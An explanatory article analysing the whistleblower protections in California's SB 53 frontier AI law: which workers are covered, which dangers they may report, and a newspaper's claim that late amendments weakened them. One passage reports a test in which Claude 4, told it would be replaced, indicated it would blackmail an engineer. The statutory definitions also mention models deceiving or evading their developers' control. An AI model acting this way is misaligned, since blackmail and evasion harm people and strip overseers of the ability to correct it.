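# Whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the report that they were weakened

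## The law, the newspaper's report and how whistleblower protection works

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. One part forbids those companies to punish certain employees for reporting certain dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. On 29 December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press, a local newspaper, published an investigation by Jason Winshell, who reported that amendments in the last weeks before passage had narrowed both the group of workers who qualify for protection and the problems they may report. The enacted text partly confirms this. It protects only a limited group of employees when they report a danger that breaks no law, and it leaves out contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill covered. The article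 is wrong about other parts of the statute, mostly because it omits an older California law that protects every employee and now covers breaches of SB 53.

State officials had described the protections as broader than they are. The Office of the Governor of California said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law protects whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, promised in the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the law would protect employees who reveal evidence of "critical risk", a term from an earlier draft that does not appear in the enacted text. Neither office mentioned in its announcement that only some employees qualify. Much of Winshell's complaint is about this difference between the advertised and actual protections.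 He wrote that the law's dense wording creates "a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections".

### Five questions

In April 2025, staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) without information from insiders. This gave lawmakers a practical reason to want reports from AI company employees. Because companies can fire these employees, whistleblower protection limits how companies may retaliate against those who report.

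The Working Group, a panel of experts that Newsom convened in September 2024, gave a standard definition of whistleblower protections in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025): legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct or other wrongdoing within an organisation. Retaliation means firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing somebody for reporting. To turn this definition into a rule that a court can apply, legislators have to answer five questions. Does the law protect every employee, only some, or also contractors, board members and outside testers? May these people report only breaches of law, or also dangers that no law forbids? Whom may they report to, for example a regulator, a manager or a journalist? Which kinds of treatment does the law prohibit, and do they include contracts that pay people to agree in advance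 to stay silent? What can a worker get from a court or an agency if the company retaliates anyway?

The law protects a warning only if the worker, the subject and the recipient all qualify. If any one of them doesn't, the worker is unprotected, even if the warning was correct or the company behaved badly. The Working Group noted that existing laws tend to protect a disclosure only when it concerns an appropriate topic and follows the established reporting route. Once a worker has met those conditions, the rules on treatment and remedy determine how much a company stands to lose by retaliating, which matters when the company is very rich.

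### The rule that already applied to every employee

Before California passed any law on frontier AI, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) already protected whistleblowers in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. An employee who turns out to be mistaken can therefore still be protected.

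The section bans more than firing people who report. An employer may not adopt a policy that stops employees from reporting. It also may not punish employees because it suspects they are about to report, because they refused to take part in an illegal act, or because a relative made a report. An employer that breaks these rules owes the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies, and a court may order it to pay the worker's legal fees. The section does not stop an employer from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could matter a good deal in the AI industry. The new whistleblower sections of SB 53 contain no such exception.

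Section 1102.5 has two limits, and most of the argument over SB 53 is about how far the new law moved them.

The section protects employees, whom the Division of Labor Standards Enforcement calls "the protected class" in its workplace notice *Whistleblowers Are Protected* (2021). Some agency workers may also be covered, because the section counts a "client employer", a business that takes workers from a labour contractor, as an employer. Independent contractors cannot qualify this way. The Institute for Law & AI observed in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that this matters more in AI than elsewhere, because the leading companies often give contractors safety-relevant work such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

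Under Section 1102.5, the report must also concern a violation of law. If an engineer learns that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and her employer releases it anyway, the section doesn't cover her report unless a statute or regulation forbids the release. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet defended this limit in a joint letter objecting to SB 53, reproduced in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They wrote that existing whistleblower laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", so that everyone knows where the line is, and that people in AI research may disagree sharply about which actions constitute a risk. Tying protection to illegality does make the rule clearer, but it is useful only where the law already forbids the dangerous conduct, and the Institute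 for Law & AI noted that new risks from AI often involve no clear violation.

### What SB 53 requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (roughly, risks of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage), and must comply with it. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it has assessed the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency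 report by the time it releases a new model, and a large one must include summaries of its risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not make them about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaches these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for.

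Because these duties are now state law, Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach with reasonable cause to believe it occurred. The new whistleblower section expressly does not limit Section 1102.5, including the rights of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations. ("Covered employee" is the statute's term for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.) So an accountant at a large developer who reasonably believes that the company hid a critical safety incident from the state can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it, even though her job has nothing to do with safety.

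A company must comply with the framework it publishes, so how much its workforce at large may report depends partly on how much the company chose to promise in it. The company writes the framework itself, and the Legislature's analysts pointed out that the bill prescribes no particular standards for it. If the company promises to run a certain test before every release and then skips it, it has broken the law, and any employee may report that. An ordinary employee probably has no violation to report if the company never promised the test, even though skipping it may be just as dangerous.

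Unlike Section 1102.5, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The Public Press report is mainly about this added protection.

It is not entirely clear how many companies these rules bind. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. The count did not include Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, although Anthropic had written to legislators in support of a bill that would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The count depends on what companies disclose about their training runs, and models released since January have probably made it out of date.

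### From the veto to the newspaper report

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could "give the public a false sense of security" and that the state needed rules informed by empirical analysis. He then convened the Working Group. SB 53 still selects developers by computing power, despite his first objection, but it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The Legislature's analysts called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

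The main dates, with the legislative ones from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), are these:

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 17 June 2025: the Working Group publishes its final report.
- 5 September 2025: the Assembly adopts the last of the bill's seven rounds of amendments, three days after the sixth.
- 13 September 2025: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, which completes passage.
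- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs the bill.
- 29 December 2025: the Public Press report appears.
- 1 January 2026: the law takes effect.

Part of the industry had come to support the bill by the time it was signed. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill and Meta called it a positive step, while the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet stayed opposed.

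### What the Public Press reported

Others had criticised the whistleblower provisions before Winshell. In October, Luskin (2025) wrote in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law was a step forward in giving employees a secure channel for their concerns, but, as the title suggests, she found the protections inadequate overall. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* noted that legislators had made a last-minute cut to protections for outside organisations that test models. Winshell also tried to find out who had asked for the changes. He questioned Wiener at a press event on 10 November, requested legislative records, and compared the law with those of other industries. The article discloses that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported his reporting with a grant, but most of his claims concern the wording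 of public documents, which anyone can check. In March 2026, the Bay Area radio station KALW broadcast an interview with him, Khalid's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026), and the newspaper revised the article a day later.

His case against the law comes down to six claims, given here as Winshell made them:

1. Only safety staff qualify. The final wording restricts protection to employees in critical safety roles and excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff.
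2. Contractors and board members are out. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and in the AI industry contractors often outnumber employees.
3. Harm must usually come first. Workers may report four types of critical safety incident. Three of these require that injury or death has already occurred, and for the fourth the worker has to predict a catastrophe accurately. A table in the article has SB 53 down as "Not protected" before harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press (2025) was milder in its own one-sentence summary, where the condition is "serious harm or extreme risk".
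4. Earlier insiders would have been exposed. Many of the people who have spoken out about unsafe practices at California's AI companies could lawfully have faced dismissal, discipline or a lawsuit under these terms, either because they held the wrong job or because they caught the problem before it did any damage.
5. Other industries' laws are stronger. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect more workers in more circumstances, and so does California's own health care law. SB 1047 would have done so too.
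6. Industry bargaining caused the change. Wiener made or accepted the narrowing amendments while negotiating with industry in the final weeks, and dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener, when Winshell asked him soon after passage to explain the late amendments, said he could not recall the details.

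## Which workers are protected

Winshell's complaints that only safety staff qualify and that contractors and board members are excluded both concern the definition of a covered employee. SB 53 as enacted defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Employees without that responsibility may still report breaches of the law, but SB 53 does not protect people who are not employees.

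A critical safety incident is any of four events: (1) someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), resulting in death, injury or loss of property; (2) a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; (3) a developer loses control of a model, resulting in death or injury; or (4) a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition of a covered employee refers to people who work on the *risk* of such incidents, so an employee can qualify even if her company has never had one.

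### How the definition changed

The draft of SB 53 printed on 27 March 2025 protected everyone who worked for a developer for wages or a salary, as well as its corporate officers. It also counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees, but only those "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk. That clause described the risk in terms the bill never defined, apparently left over from SB 1047. The draft also defined a contractor as a firm together with certain people who run it, so a freelance tester working alone might not have counted.

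The drafters had fixed this by July. The bill text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), named independent contractors, freelancers, workers supplied by a labour contractor and board members, again on condition that they were involved with catastrophic risk. Under a new rule, no contract could stop an outside firm that helped a developer assess or manage that risk, or the firm's staff, from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The rule did not mention retaliation, so a developer could still have dropped a testing firm whose report it disliked.

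| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | All | All | Only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Corporate officers | All | All | Not named, so they must qualify as covered employees |
| Contractors and unpaid advisers | Those involved with the risk | Those involved with the risk, expressly including freelancers and agency workers | Removed |
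| Board members | Not named | Those involved with the risk | Removed |
| Outside firms that assess risk, and their staff | Firms and certain managers, if they counted as contractors | Developers may not gag them | Removed |
| Developers bound | Those that had trained a model with computing worth at least $100 million | Those above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Those above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |

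The test that first limited contractors thus came to limit employees, but with different wording. Contractors only had to be "involved with" work on the risk, whereas employees must now be "responsible for" it, which suggests an assigned duty. However, the work now has to concern critical safety incidents rather than catastrophes, and some of these incidents can be much smaller, such as a loss of control that injures one person.

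The test for employees was a late addition, absent from the July text but present in the text of 5 September. LegiScan records one other amendment between them, on 2 September. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press, places the narrowing between the versions of 2 and 5 September and links to an annotated copy of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, is consistent with that timing because it mentions recent amendments that went into print late the week before.

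Legislators heard less about the new limit on which employees are protected than about the removal of contractors. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens with a list of the significant ways in which the bill had shrunk. The list includes the removal of contractors, but the limit on employees appears only later, in the provision-by-provision description. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary prepared for the Senate's final vote, mentions a "covered employee" without defining the term, and elsewhere describes protection for employees who report risks or violations without mentioning the limit.

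Winshell is right that the final text is much narrower than the drafts, but he makes the drafts sound broader than they were. They covered contractors and board members only if they worked on the risk, whereas he wrote in the San Francisco Public Press that any contractor or board member could qualify. His description of the excluded staff as "low- and mid-level" is also inaccurate, because the definition depends on what people do, not their rank. It covers a junior analyst who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon but excludes a vice-president of sales.

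The bill's coverage expanded in one respect after the July draft, which did not protect people who worked for a developer with revenue of $100 million or less, however powerful its models were. The enacted law bans retaliation by every frontier developer, but requires only the large ones to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### What the other employees keep and what they lack

Employees outside the covered class keep their right under Section 1102.5 to report violations. The March draft had no clause about this, and the July draft had only a short one stating that the new section did not limit Section 1102.5. The enacted clause expressly names these employees and covers violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. For example, a personnel officer may report her company for punishing a safety researcher who made a protected report, and an employee may report a large developer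 for never setting up its internal channel.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the same right allows employees for the first time to correct a company's statements about its safety framework and incident reporting, but only when speaking to the authorities.

These employees are not protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose two people at a large developer learn that a new model can carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own. The company has said nothing false about the danger, has complied with its framework and has no incident to report. SB 53 protects a researcher whose job is to assess such risks and who reports the danger to the Attorney General, provided that she has reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial. It does not protect an engineer on the product team who has seen the same test results and is fired for reporting them.

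SB 53 also has smaller gaps. It forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by Section 1102.5, but it has no matching rule for anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI noted that SB 53's own protections do not extend to employees' relatives, which could discourage reporting in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects relatives only when the report concerns a violation, so a safety researcher who reports a lawful danger may expose a spouse at the same company to retaliation.

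The comparison table in the Public Press report lists violations of law among the things workers may report under SB 53, but it wrongly gives the protected group for violations as "Only an employee in a narrow safety role". Luskin noticed the clause about employees who are not covered but found its purpose unclear. She took it as a tacit admission that many potential whistleblowers fall outside the law, and thought they would not have the rights SB 53 grants if they spoke up. That is true when they report dangers that break no law, but employees who report violations have rights under Section 1102.5, which the clause cites.

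Luskin also noted that California's courts allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, a claim that does not depend on SB 53's definitions. She was unsure whether the new law leaves this claim intact. Under a general provision near the end of the act, its duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, which suggests that the claim survives. An engineer dismissed for reporting a danger that broke no law might try it, though with much less certainty than a covered employee would have.

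### Who is "responsible for" the risk

SB 53 does not explain what makes an employee responsible for a risk. The broadest reading that the Institute for Law & AI considered would cover a substantial share of a developer's staff, including anyone with any responsibility for information security. The theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, and people who guard the company's systems are in some sense addressing that risk. The narrowest reading would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thought that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, and that the question may end up in court.

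Some features of the text favour a broad reading. The California Legislature directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The words "assessing, managing, or addressing" are alternatives, so an employee who only assesses a risk qualifies even if she has no power to address it. The whistleblower chapter also has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Damage to or loss of property is enough for the theft of model weights to count under that definition, whereas the chapter on developers' duties requires death or injury. This brings ordinary security work much closer to the whistleblower definition. How close may depend on whether stolen weights are themselves lost property. The chapter on developers' duties defines property to include intangible things, but the whistleblower chapter does not define it.

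Other features of the text suggest narrower coverage. The drafters had used "involved with" for contractors but chose the stricter "responsible for" for employees. They also included a clause preserving the rights of employees who are not covered, which would have little effect if nearly everyone at a developer were covered. The institute's middle position seems the most plausible, with coverage extending beyond a small catastrophic-risk team but well short of the whole technical staff.

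Some cases remain unclear. A security engineer who controls access to the weights has a good claim to be covered, as does an analyst who watches for customers seeking help with weapons. A lawyer who checks whether the company is following its safety framework may or may not be covered. An engineer who trains the models probably does not qualify unless her duties include work on risk, although she may be the first to notice that a model is deceiving its developers.

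The new section does not protect a worker who reports a real danger in the honest but mistaken belief that she is a covered employee. The standard of "reasonable cause to believe" applies only to what her information discloses, not to her own status. Luskin predicted that the law's many qualifications would make lawsuits long and expensive, and a company can dispute a worker's status before anyone considers whether her warning was right.

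The employer also has some control over who qualifies, because it assigns the responsibilities. A company that moves a researcher off safety work may end her coverage, and the statute does not specify whether she must hold the responsibility when she learns of the danger, when she reports it or when the company retaliates. Companies must decide for themselves who is covered, because they have to notify covered employees of their rights. They may either post a notice in the workplace or write to each covered employee once a year and obtain an acknowledgement, which requires a list of names. Being on the list would be good evidence that a worker is covered, but a worker left off it could still argue that she is, because coverage depends on her responsibilities and not on the company's list.

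No court ruling or official guidance on the phrase appears to have been published as of early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised information about covered employees' reports. The annual reports may give a first idea of how much employees use the protection.

### Contractors, red-teamers and auditors

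In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that, because of recent amendments, third parties such as red-teamers and auditors "are not protected by the whistleblower protections". Under the bill's text two months earlier, a freelance red-teamer would have had the same protection from retaliation as an employee, and a testing firm's staff would at least have been free to talk to the authorities. SB 53 now does not forbid developers from using contracts to stop outside testers from telling the state what they found.

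This matters because the law relies on outside testing as a sign of safety. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and for each new frontier model it must publish how far outside evaluators were involved. The early July version of the bill also required a developer to disclose any limits it had placed on a tester's ability to share findings with the public or with officials, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text has no such requirement, so a developer need not disclose in its transparency report whether a contract barred outside testers from sharing their results.

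The September text removed contractors, including auditors, from the whistleblower section and also dropped the bill's audit requirement. The committee's July amendments would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030, and the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing the audit. The state would then have routinely received an outsider's findings without anyone having to blow the whistle.

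Outsiders have some recourse. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. Section 1102.5 protects a testing firm's employees from retaliation by that firm for reporting a violation. But the developer is not their employer, and it can end the firm's contract or its access to models, which may be enough to deter them from reporting. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office may choose not to review such reports, and SB 53 does not protect the people who make them.

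The number of people this affects is hard to establish. The San Francisco Public Press gave no figures for its claim that contractors often outnumber employees. The Institute for Law & AI made the more modest claim that frontier companies commonly hire contractors for long engagements and for important roles, including management. Even if few people are affected, outside testers matter more than most contractors because developers hire them to look for the dangers the law addresses.

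### The case for a small class

The best argument for limiting which workers are protected is that it should improve the quality of reports. An ordinary employee can often judge whether somebody broke a rule, but judging whether lawful conduct might lead to a catastrophe takes expertise. The Institute for Law & AI saw an advantage in the limit because the people responsible for addressing critical safety incidents are probably also best placed to assess the risks, so the authorities should receive better-informed reports. Business groups that opposed the bill complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the law's terms for danger were "inherently subjective", and if the standard is vague, there is some case for having only specialists apply it.

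Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI defended the limit on different grounds. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. He also said his side took seriously developers' wish to protect their trade secrets and to avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers. The concern about secrets has some basis in the text, because SB 53's whistleblower section lacks the trade-secret exception in Section 1102.5, so protecting more people would increase the number who might pass on valuable information.

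Neither argument fully justifies where the Legislature drew the line. The law already screens out uninformed reports by protecting a worker only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and tied to a catastrophic risk. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will seldom meet that standard, and an engineer outside the safety team who does meet it presumably knows something worth hearing. The law also excludes experienced red-teamers who work on contract, even though they may understand a model's dangers better than most employees.

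SB 53 limits the risk to trade secrets by protecting reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not leaks to the press. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing one with other parts of government. These safeguards would work equally well if the law covered more employees. Legislators who still worried about secrets could have added the exception from Section 1102.5 and left every employee protected. The concern about unfair use is harder to dismiss, because even a confidential complaint can start a costly investigation. But all employees may already complain to the state about violations, so covering more of them would have added only complaints about dangers that break no law.

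Covering only a small class of employees can also make anonymous reporters easier to identify. The Institute for Law & AI observed that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially if only covered employees have access to the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying.

Groups that had backed earlier drafts objected to the narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the broadest possible definition best protects both the person who speaks up and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, had expected "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions and was disappointed that they were narrowed to certain people in certain parts of a company. Their case is strongest for staff who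 come across a danger by accident. An employee who runs the computers on which a model trains may see it do something alarming that the safety team never hears about, and the law gives that employee a reason not to report it.

### Which companies count

A worker also has to know whether her employer is a frontier developer, which is hard to find out. California publishes no list with the statute, and the test depends on the computing power used in training, which companies often keep secret. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). For a training run that has just begun, the test uses the computing power the company intends to use.

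The Institute for Law & AI's January 2026 list included only OpenAI and xAI, and was limited to what outsiders could confirm. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called Anthropic a frontier model developer, and the San Francisco Public Press described it as one of the large firms subject to the law. In its letter of support, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier labs, though it was not applying the statute's exact test.

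The number is almost certainly higher now. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about a hundred times as much computing power to train as models had in 2023. If growth has been anywhere near that, Anthropic and Google have very probably passed the computing threshold, and Meta may have too. All three would easily exceed $500 million in revenue, so each would be a large frontier developer as soon as it passed that threshold. OpenAI remains the clearest case of a large frontier developer. xAI's status may depend on its affiliates' revenue, which counts toward the $500 million.

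The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Labor Code's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law, so a safety researcher in a developer's London office may have no claim.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how far outsiders can verify that a company meets those definitions. Until then, an employee of a secretive developer may have to decide whether to report a danger without knowing whether the law applies to her employer.

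## Which dangers may be reported, and whether harm must come first

A covered employee also has to report the right kind of thing. The California Legislature gave her two grounds in SB 53. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses one of the following:

1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
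2. The developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and truthful statements.

Neither ground requires that anyone has been harmed, so Winshell's central claim, that harm must usually come first, is wrong as a general account of what a covered employee may report. The claim is right about some narrower cases, mainly dangers too small to count as catastrophic and incidents that a company does not disclose.

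### Why the danger ground looks ahead

Winshell's claim in the San Francisco Public Press rests on the harm tests for critical safety incidents. He describes those tests more or less correctly, but the four incidents determine who is a covered employee and which events a developer must report to the state, not what employees may report. Labor Code section 1107.1, which covers what employees may disclose, does not mention critical safety incidents, as the codified text on the legal reference site FindLaw shows.

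The wording of the danger ground covers dangers that have not yet caused harm. An activity can "pose" a danger before anything has gone wrong, and the statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model *will* contribute to a disaster. The statute separately lists harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk as one of four critical safety incidents. That phrase would make little sense if a risk counted only once it had caused harm.

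Suppose a biosecurity analyst at a frontier developer finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen, and her managers decide to release it anyway. If she has reasonable cause to believe that this creates a specific and substantial danger of mass casualties, she may tell the Attorney General before the release, even though no one has been harmed yet.

A covered employee's evidence of danger may also come from a laboratory test. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated it intended to blackmail the engineer. A developer does not have to report a model's deception as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The whistleblower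 protection for reporting dangers has no exception for tests, so an employee could rely on such a result if she reasonably believed the same behaviour might lead to a catastrophe in real use.

Companies on both sides of the debate understood the whistleblower section to cover reports of danger, and neither side's letter described it as a list of past incidents. Anthropic's letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, described protection for reports of violations and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. The business groups that objected to the section quoted the same wording about danger and complained that it was subjective.

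SB 53 does not protect employees simply for reporting a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and injures a technician, and the company notifies the state on time. An employee who then tells the Attorney General about the accident has not disclosed a failure to report it, so SB 53 protects her only if the accident points to a catastrophic danger or to some other breach.

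It is fairly easy to see why Winshell merged the two. The whistleblower chapter defines the four incidents at length just before it sets out what employees may disclose, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new harm tests among the ways the bill had narrowed. His account of the fourth incident suggests where he went wrong. He described it as the accurate prediction of a catastrophe, which is close to the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the fourth incident is deception by a model. So the forward-looking ground appears in his article, but as a rare exception within a list of incidents.

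In November, Winshell asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who report concerns before harm occurs. "I think it would be before or after," Wiener answered. The San Francisco Public Press added that, according to critics, this was true only in the catastrophic scenario. Wiener was right about reports of danger, and the critics were right that the law covers these reports only when the danger is catastrophic. The article's comparison table goes further than the critics did and lists the law as offering no protection before harm occurs.

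### Where harm still has to come first

The critics' point matters most for smaller dangers. A loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident, and an employee responsible for that risk is a covered employee. But if she warns that such an accident could happen, the law's protection for reporting dangers does not cover her, because an injury to one person is not a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI listed among the law's limitations that it creates no protection for people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident, even through internal channels.

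Winshell's account is close to correct for a danger of this size that breaks no rule. SB 53 gives the employee no protection until someone is hurt. The developer must then report the accident, and if it doesn't, she may report that failure. The Legislature used a broad set of risks to decide which employees to protect, but it protected their warnings about only the largest of those risks.

Concealing an incident is a violation only if the company had to report it, and every kind of reportable incident except deception by a model requires actual harm.

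Suppose hackers copy a model's weights and the company tells nobody. Under the July bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the theft alone was a critical safety incident, so the company would have had to report it, and an employee could have reported the company for staying silent. Under the enacted law, the company has failed to report an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Winshell correctly wrote that the amendments removed the duty to report code theft unless physical harm occurred. The whistleblower chapter's broader definition does not help the employee, because it affects only who is covered.

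She may have other grounds for a report. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so she could report the danger if the stolen model might help someone build a biological weapon. A large developer's safety framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, so if the thieves got in because the company had skipped a promised safeguard, she could report that violation even if nobody was hurt. Most of the act's other duties have no harm test either.

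The second ground covers a developer that "has violated" the act. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, so a developer that hasn't reported one before the deadline has not yet broken that rule. This suggests that an employee who learns of a plan to hide an incident has to wait until the deadline passes, unless she can also point to a catastrophic danger.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that employees will probably be able to rely on it only when an incident has already caused harm and more harm is imminent. The exception is deception by a model, which need not have caused harm already.

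An employee may also find it hard to learn whether her company has reported an incident, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law. But she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it has not. The Institute for Law & AI saw a useful side effect in this standard, which gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have notified the state, to avoid unnecessary complaints to the Attorney General.

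### What makes a risk catastrophic

Since the danger ground covers only dangers that result from a catastrophic risk, a great deal depends on how the California Legislature defined that term. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model. And it must be a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of these outcomes:

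- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

In that incident, the model must be doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
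- evading the control of its developer or user

The whistleblower chapter applies this test to any foundation model, while the chapter on developers' duties applies it only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A covered employee may therefore report a danger from one of her company's smaller foundation models, even though the company has no duty to publish a transparency report about that model.

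#### The number of people

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although legislative summaries often describe it as 50 deaths. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would apparently qualify. One that killed exactly 50 and injured nobody would qualify only if it also did more than $1 billion in damage.

A danger that could harm at most 40 people is therefore too small. The definition depends on the risk of harming more than 50 people, not the most likely number of victims. For example, one model might be almost certain to kill 40 people and unable to kill more, while another has a 10% chance of killing 300 people and will otherwise kill nobody. Only the second can pose a catastrophic risk, although it kills fewer people on average (0.1 × 300 = 30). This assumes that a 10% chance is "material", a term the statute does not define.

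The Institute for Law & AI called the threshold unprecedented, because whistleblower laws elsewhere, such as New York's, protect warnings of significant harm to even one person. It also objected to the implication that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report to the government if a large developer is ignoring it.

#### The sum of money

The $1 billion alternative may protect whistleblowers less than it appears to. Suppose a model could steal $2 billion from bank accounts without human supervision and without physically hurting anyone. This is a catastrophic risk, because the conduct is theft and the loss is large enough. But an employee who reports it also needs reasonable cause to believe in a danger to "public health or safety", and a purely financial loss may not be one. The July text would have protected her, since it required only that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic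 risk. A court might still read "safety" broadly, because the act requires liberal interpretation, but she could not be sure of that.

The final law clearly covers threats of death and serious injury, but it is doubtful whether it covers threats to property alone. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had this almost backwards when she told the San Francisco Public Press that the law covered only threats relating to "catastrophic property damage or catastrophic property loss".

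#### The single incident

Suppose a model gives expert help with chemical weapons to 20 unconnected people, and each kills 10 people in a different month. The total is 200 deaths, but no attack comes near the threshold, so this danger probably falls outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argued that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

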